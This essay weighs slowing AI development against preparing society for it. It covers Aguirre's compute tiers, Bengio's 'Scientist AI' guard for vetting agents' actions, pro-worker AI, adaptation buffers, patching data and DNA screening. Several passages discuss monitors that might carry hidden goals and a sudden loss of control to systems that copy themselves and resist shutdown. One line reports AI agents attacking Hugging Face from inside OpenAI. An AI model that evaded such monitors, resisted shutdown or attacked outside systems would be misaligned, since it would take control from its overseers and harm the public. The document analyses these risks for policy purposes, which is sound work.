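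Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, take clean energy as their model, because developing low-emission technologies sooner reduces the harm from climate change. For riskier fields such as synthetic biology and AI, they propose developing defences, safety methods and safer substitutes sooner. They claim only that people can sometimes foresee a technology's effects well enough to do this.

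Deciding which technologies are protective is hard. In 2002 Bostrom put superintelligence among those worth hastening, because it could help with other dangers and people would have to face its own dangers eventually. Many who use his idea today would put it first among those to delay. A model that finds software flaws is even harder to classify, since it helps whoever uses it first.

### Aguirre's tools

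In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) classifies AI by three properties. A system is autonomous if it can carry out long tasks without much supervision, general if it can do many kinds of work, and intelligent if it matches human experts at what it does best. He thinks the gravest dangers come from combining all three. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can but does nothing else, and training it took about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4.

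He would stop superintelligence with two hard limits, 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running a system. The second limit, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100 chips, is there because supervisors could fail to keep up with a system that runs extremely fast. Governments would enforce both limits through the chip supply chain, using the checks described earlier, which have the same weaknesses here. Below the limits, the requirements would depend on how many of the three properties a system has. In the table, a "safety case" is a developer's documented argument that a system is safe enough.

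| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| 1 | Strong in one | No requirement | A safety case for some uses |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | A safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety plan | Guaranteed limits on harm and a permanent off-switch |
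| 4 | Above either compute limit | Forbidden | Forbidden |

In March 2025 Aguirre rated GPT-4 as strong only in generality. GPT-6 Astra can do expert work in several fields with little supervision, so it looks like at least a tier 3 system. If Fithian's estimate of its training compute is right, it is also close to the 10²⁷ limit. Passing Aguirre's plan today could mean withdrawing products that people already use, and he warns that deployed systems are exceedingly difficult to roll back.

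The remaining AI industry would still be large. *Keep the Future Human* describes expert systems for particular sciences, "oracles" that answer questions but take no action, and larger systems assembled from parts that people can inspect. Aguirre wants an "Apollo project" to rewrite vulnerable software and to prove mathematically that an AI's off-switch works. Researchers can already prove simple properties of short programs, but they are far from doing so for a frontier model. He concedes that cures for some diseases would take longer, and he says only that people could "maybe" manage even these tools.

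### Bengio's scientist without goals

Yoshua Bengio proposes going further and building AI without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he co-wrote, describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would propose theories to explain the available data and assign each a probability. The other would use those theories to answer questions and estimate how uncertain the answers were. While a conventional language model learns to imitate what people write, the Scientist AI would treat a sentence as evidence about its writer, who might be lying or mistaken.

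The Scientist AI could also guard other AI systems. Before an agent acted, the guard would estimate the chance that the action would cause serious harm and block it if the chance was above a limit. Companies could keep their agents, which makes this part of the proposal easier for them to accept. But to assess the agent's plans, the guard may need to be about as capable as the agent. It also has to stay free of hidden goals at that level of capability, which nobody has yet shown with a frontier-scale system. In June 2025 Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build a Scientist AI.

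A person could still turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action is most likely to achieve a goal and having a simple program carry out the answer. Aguirre similarly concedes in a footnote that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

### Acemoglu's case for complementing workers

The economist Daron Acemoglu wants to redirect AI for a different reason. He, David Autor and Simon Johnson argue in *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023) that companies put too much effort into replacing people and too little into making them more capable. For instance, an electrician with a good diagnostic tool could take on harder repairs, and a nurse could make more decisions. Technology raises the demand for labour more reliably when it creates new tasks for workers than when it automates the tasks they already do.

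American taxes favour replacing workers with machines. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo calculated in 2020 that labour faced an effective tax rate of 25.5 to 33.5 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for capital. A machine can therefore be cheaper than a person even if it does the job slightly worse. Acemoglu would even out the taxes, fund research on tools for workers, and give employees a say in how their employers introduce AI.

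There is decent evidence that complementary tools work. When a software company gave about 5,000 customer-support staff an AI assistant that suggested replies, they resolved around 15 per cent more problems an hour, and novices improved by about twice that much. The Stanford payroll study discussed earlier found that the fall in young workers' employment was concentrated in occupations where AI mostly automates tasks, while their employment held up in occupations where people mostly used AI to help them.

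However, better tools for workers would do little about dangerous capabilities. AI that makes biologists more productive is good for the labour market, but it could help them design weapons as well as vaccines.

### Will customers choose agents?

The best-known objection to all three proposals comes from Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A tool has to wait for a person, who is slow and expensive. An agent can also choose which experiments to run and which data to collect, so it may learn faster as well as work faster. Companies that sell tools would then lose customers to companies that sell agents.

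The evidence of demand largely supports this. Anthropic said that Claude Code, its programming agent, reached $1 billion in annualised revenue six months after its general release in May 2025. That September, the company reported that 77 per cent of business use through its programming interface was automation, in which the customer hands over a task, compared with about half of the use on its consumer site. OpenAI's researchers also now rely heavily on agents. This demand comes mostly from software and AI research, where results are easy to check. Demand may be weaker elsewhere, but autonomous agents in AI research could speed up AI development itself.

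The AI Now Institute disputes that this path is inevitable. It argues that the promise of human-level AI attracts investment and crowds out debate about what else to build, and that the Biden and Trump administrations both helped companies race. This is a fair point about the industry's scale, but it does not explain why OpenAI's own researchers choose agents for their work.

Liability changes prices, though, and markets respond to them. Suppose an agent saves its user $100 per task and causes an average of $50 of harm to other people, while a supervised tool saves $60 and causes $5 of harm. If the developer doesn't have to pay for the harm, the user saves $40 more with the agent. If the developer has to pay and passes on the cost, the user saves $55 with the tool and $50 with the agent.

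Aguirre would create this incentive through strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it was careful. Victims could recover the full amount from any of the companies responsible. A developer could avoid strict liability by showing that its system is small, weak, narrow, passive or controllable. Reckless executives could face criminal penalties.

Liability works poorly for the largest harms, because a company can't lose more than it owns. A 1-in-10,000 chance of $100 trillion in damage has an expected cost of $10 billion. A developer worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is $100 million. Aguirre therefore wants courts to be able to halt dangerous projects, and accepts that liability can't replace regulation.

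Redirection is therefore only a partial alternative to controls. Governments can encourage useful tools without an international agreement, and probably should. But preventing everyone from building dangerous agents requires much the same monitoring as a pause.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

Preparation, by contrast, assumes that people will build and use the systems. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces harm through five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Rules for developers act on the first two stages, while adaptation acts on the other three by helping people avoid the dangerous use, defend against the initial harm and remedy its effects.

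Their main example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff and steal its designs. The company can avoid some attempts by making staff contact details harder to find. It can defend itself by training employees and letting very few of them open sensitive files. It can also limit the damage from a successful theft by leaving false documents on its servers, so that a foreign buyer doesn't know which designs to trust.

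The measures multiply, because

expected damage = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2 per cent succeed, and each success does $500,000 of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI lets them make ten times as many attempts, it rises to $100 million. Halving the number of attempts, cutting the success rate to 0.5 per cent and halving the damage per success would bring it down to about $6 million, less than before AI, even though none of these measures works perfectly.

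Bernardi and colleagues emphasise adaptation partly because controlling developers gets harder as AI gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more compute than GPT-3. Controls can also block good uses. For example, a model that refuses to discuss viruses hinders medical students as well as terrorists.

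Climate policy is similarly divided between cutting emissions and adapting to a warmer climate, and the OECD estimates that 27 per cent of climate finance goes to adaptation. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes identifying the capacities that would help a society through a particular shock and finding measurable indicators for each. Bengio and colleagues describe resilience efforts as "uneven and largely untested".

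### Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience against misuse in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They accept that their argument about slow adoption doesn't apply to attackers, but they think restricting access to models would delay attackers by a few months at most, because open-weight models are so close behind the restricted ones.

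They would set a high bar for interventions that act on predicted harm, burden companies instead of the people who misuse their products, or bypass the normal legislative process. In the 1990s, the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

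The proposed programme would pay for AI-assisted security testing at schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. Rewards for reporting security flaws would cover more than technology companies' products. Governments would also screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

The weak point of this approach is its reliance on government. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and that the US government is bad at supplying them. Their remedy for slow institutions therefore depends on those institutions becoming faster. Restricting one company is tempting partly because a president can do it with a single order.

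### How long is the adaptation buffer?

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner describes an "adaptation buffer," the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do, and they have until the buffer ends to prepare.

Toner thinks permanently restricting a fixed capability is hopeless. She compares it to a world in which making a nuclear bomb takes less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. Limits on the frontier are more realistic, since only a few developers can afford the most powerful computing clusters.

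Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, puts the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Both figures are uncertain guides to how long society has to prepare before frontier capabilities spread. The real lag may be longer, because some developers tune their models to do well on tests. But the capabilities would spread sooner if someone stole a closed model or got around its safeguards.

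Installing a software update is one of the simplest defences, yet organisations often take more than four months to do it. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* examined software flaws that attackers were already exploiting and for which a fix was available. After 30 days, 85 per cent of cases were still unpatched, falling to 47 per cent after 60 days, 20 per cent after six months and 8 per cent after a year.

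The table compares these figures with the buffer, assuming organisations patch at a steady proportional rate between the measured dates. The last column allows 90 days to write the fix, the deadline Google's security researchers usually give software makers.

| Length of the buffer | Unpatched at the end if the fix exists at the start | Unpatched at the end if the fix takes 90 days |
|---|---|---|
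| 4 months | 30% | 82% |
| 7 months | 17% | 30% |
| 12 months | 8% | 12% |

Security teams knew these flaws were urgent, so obscure ones probably stay open longer. The organisations slowest to fix flaws also tend to have little money for security. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for the flaw that the WannaCry attack exploited 59 days later. The attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England.

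AI can help write security fixes faster, but hospitals still have to test them and take machines out of service to install them. Attackers can also use AI to work out a flaw from its published fix. Defenders keep access to better models than attackers can download, but Toner considers this only part of a defence, because someone has to build those models into products that people use.

She suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay publishing the parameters of a model with a new dangerous ability, and researchers can get better at predicting such abilities. Three months' warning helps a defender as much as three months' delay. A delay observed only by American companies would achieve little, because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models.

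Slower development also helps, though how much depends on who slows down. Suppose defenders need nine months to prepare for each new threat and the buffer gives them four, so society is exposed to each threat for five months. If a new threat appears every two and a half months, society is exposed to two at any time on average. If only frontier developers halve their pace, a new threat appears every five months and the average falls to one. If open-weight developers also halve their pace, the buffer doubles to eight months and society is exposed to each threat for only one month, or about a fifth of the time.

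### What defenders have done with their time

The largest test of early access began in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that make or maintain important software. That month, Mozilla released a version of its Firefox browser that fixed 271 flaws the model had found. Firefox updates itself on most computers, so its users were safer within days.

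When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, it said that more than 99 per cent of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. The company had only recently reported many of them, but volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source code and can't review thousands of reports at once. Narayanan and Kapoor call Glasswing important but insufficient, which seems right. The project shows that early access works very well for an organisation with engineers to write fixes and a quick way to deliver them.

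Biological defences are slower. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check whether an order matches a dangerous organism, but in a test published in 2024, researchers disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them. Microsoft scientists reported in 2025 that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software missed them. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. Screening can evidently improve once someone looks for its weaknesses, but buyers can still avoid it by finding a supplier that doesn't screen.

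Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. OpenAI had written that February that its models were close to this ability. If open-weight models trail the leading models by four to seven months, the buffer had probably run out before 2026. Meanwhile, the White House ordered its DNA screening rules revised within 90 days and missed the deadline.

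The practical obstacles to making a biological weapon have given some protection, because obtaining materials and learning to handle them have still taken skill. In a randomised trial with 153 novices and mid-2025 models, those who had AI were no more likely to complete a series of laboratory tasks than those who had only the internet. But the trial is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Vaccines also take time, even in an emergency. The first authorised Covid-19 vaccine came nearly 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome.

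Income support is different because it can arrive after the harm. The US Treasury began sending pandemic payments less than three weeks after Congress approved them in March 2020. Evidence on how longer schemes affect employment is mixed but fairly reassuring. In an American experiment that began in 2020, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group, and the share in work fell by two percentage points. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil revenue since 1982, with no measurable fall in overall employment. Aguirre suggests a similar public fund for AI, which would own shares in the companies and pay everyone a dividend.

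Income support is difficult to provide at scale. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, around a tenth of national output. Wage insurance is much cheaper, because it pays only part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. A study of an American scheme for older workers displaced by trade found that it got people back to work sooner and raised their earnings. But those workers were looking for work when jobs were plentiful. No experiment has tested what happens if AI displaces people in many occupations at once.

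### When the first failure is the last

Preparation can replace slowing AI development when society can survive the early failures and learn from them. Job losses usually meet that condition if governments are willing to pay for support. Most scams and data thefts also meet it. For a severe attack on a power grid, preparation may be enough if operators have spare equipment and can finish their defences before attackers get the capability. If they can't, the release of some models has to be delayed to give them more time.

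Defences against irreversible harm need to be much more reliable than defences against harm that can be repaired. A defence that stops 99 per cent of attacks is excellent against fraud, but against 100 independent attempts to cause a catastrophe, it leaves a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. Keeping that chance below 5 per cent would require a defence that fails no more than about once in 2,000 attempts, and nobody could establish that rate by waiting for failures. Bostrom made this point in 2002, when he listed the futility of trial and error among the defining features of existential risks.

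There may also be no adaptation buffer for loss of control. A buffer exists only if a capability is safe in its developer's hands until others obtain it, and here the danger could come from the newest model itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were running inside OpenAI. Toner says her argument does not apply to AI takeover, and that she is much less optimistic about adapting to it.

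In some cases, people may lose control of AI slowly enough for adaptation to help. Bernardi and colleagues include a case in which people gradually hand over decisions to AI. A government could notice this and require people to make certain decisions themselves. A sudden loss of control to a system that can copy itself and resist shutdown would leave no time for this kind of response. Protection has to come earlier, from limits on which systems developers train and run, or from proof that developers can control them.

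Slowing AI development can't replace preparation either. Open-weight models already in circulation will remain available during any pause, and a hospital with unpatched scanners will be just as vulnerable to attacks that use them as it was before.
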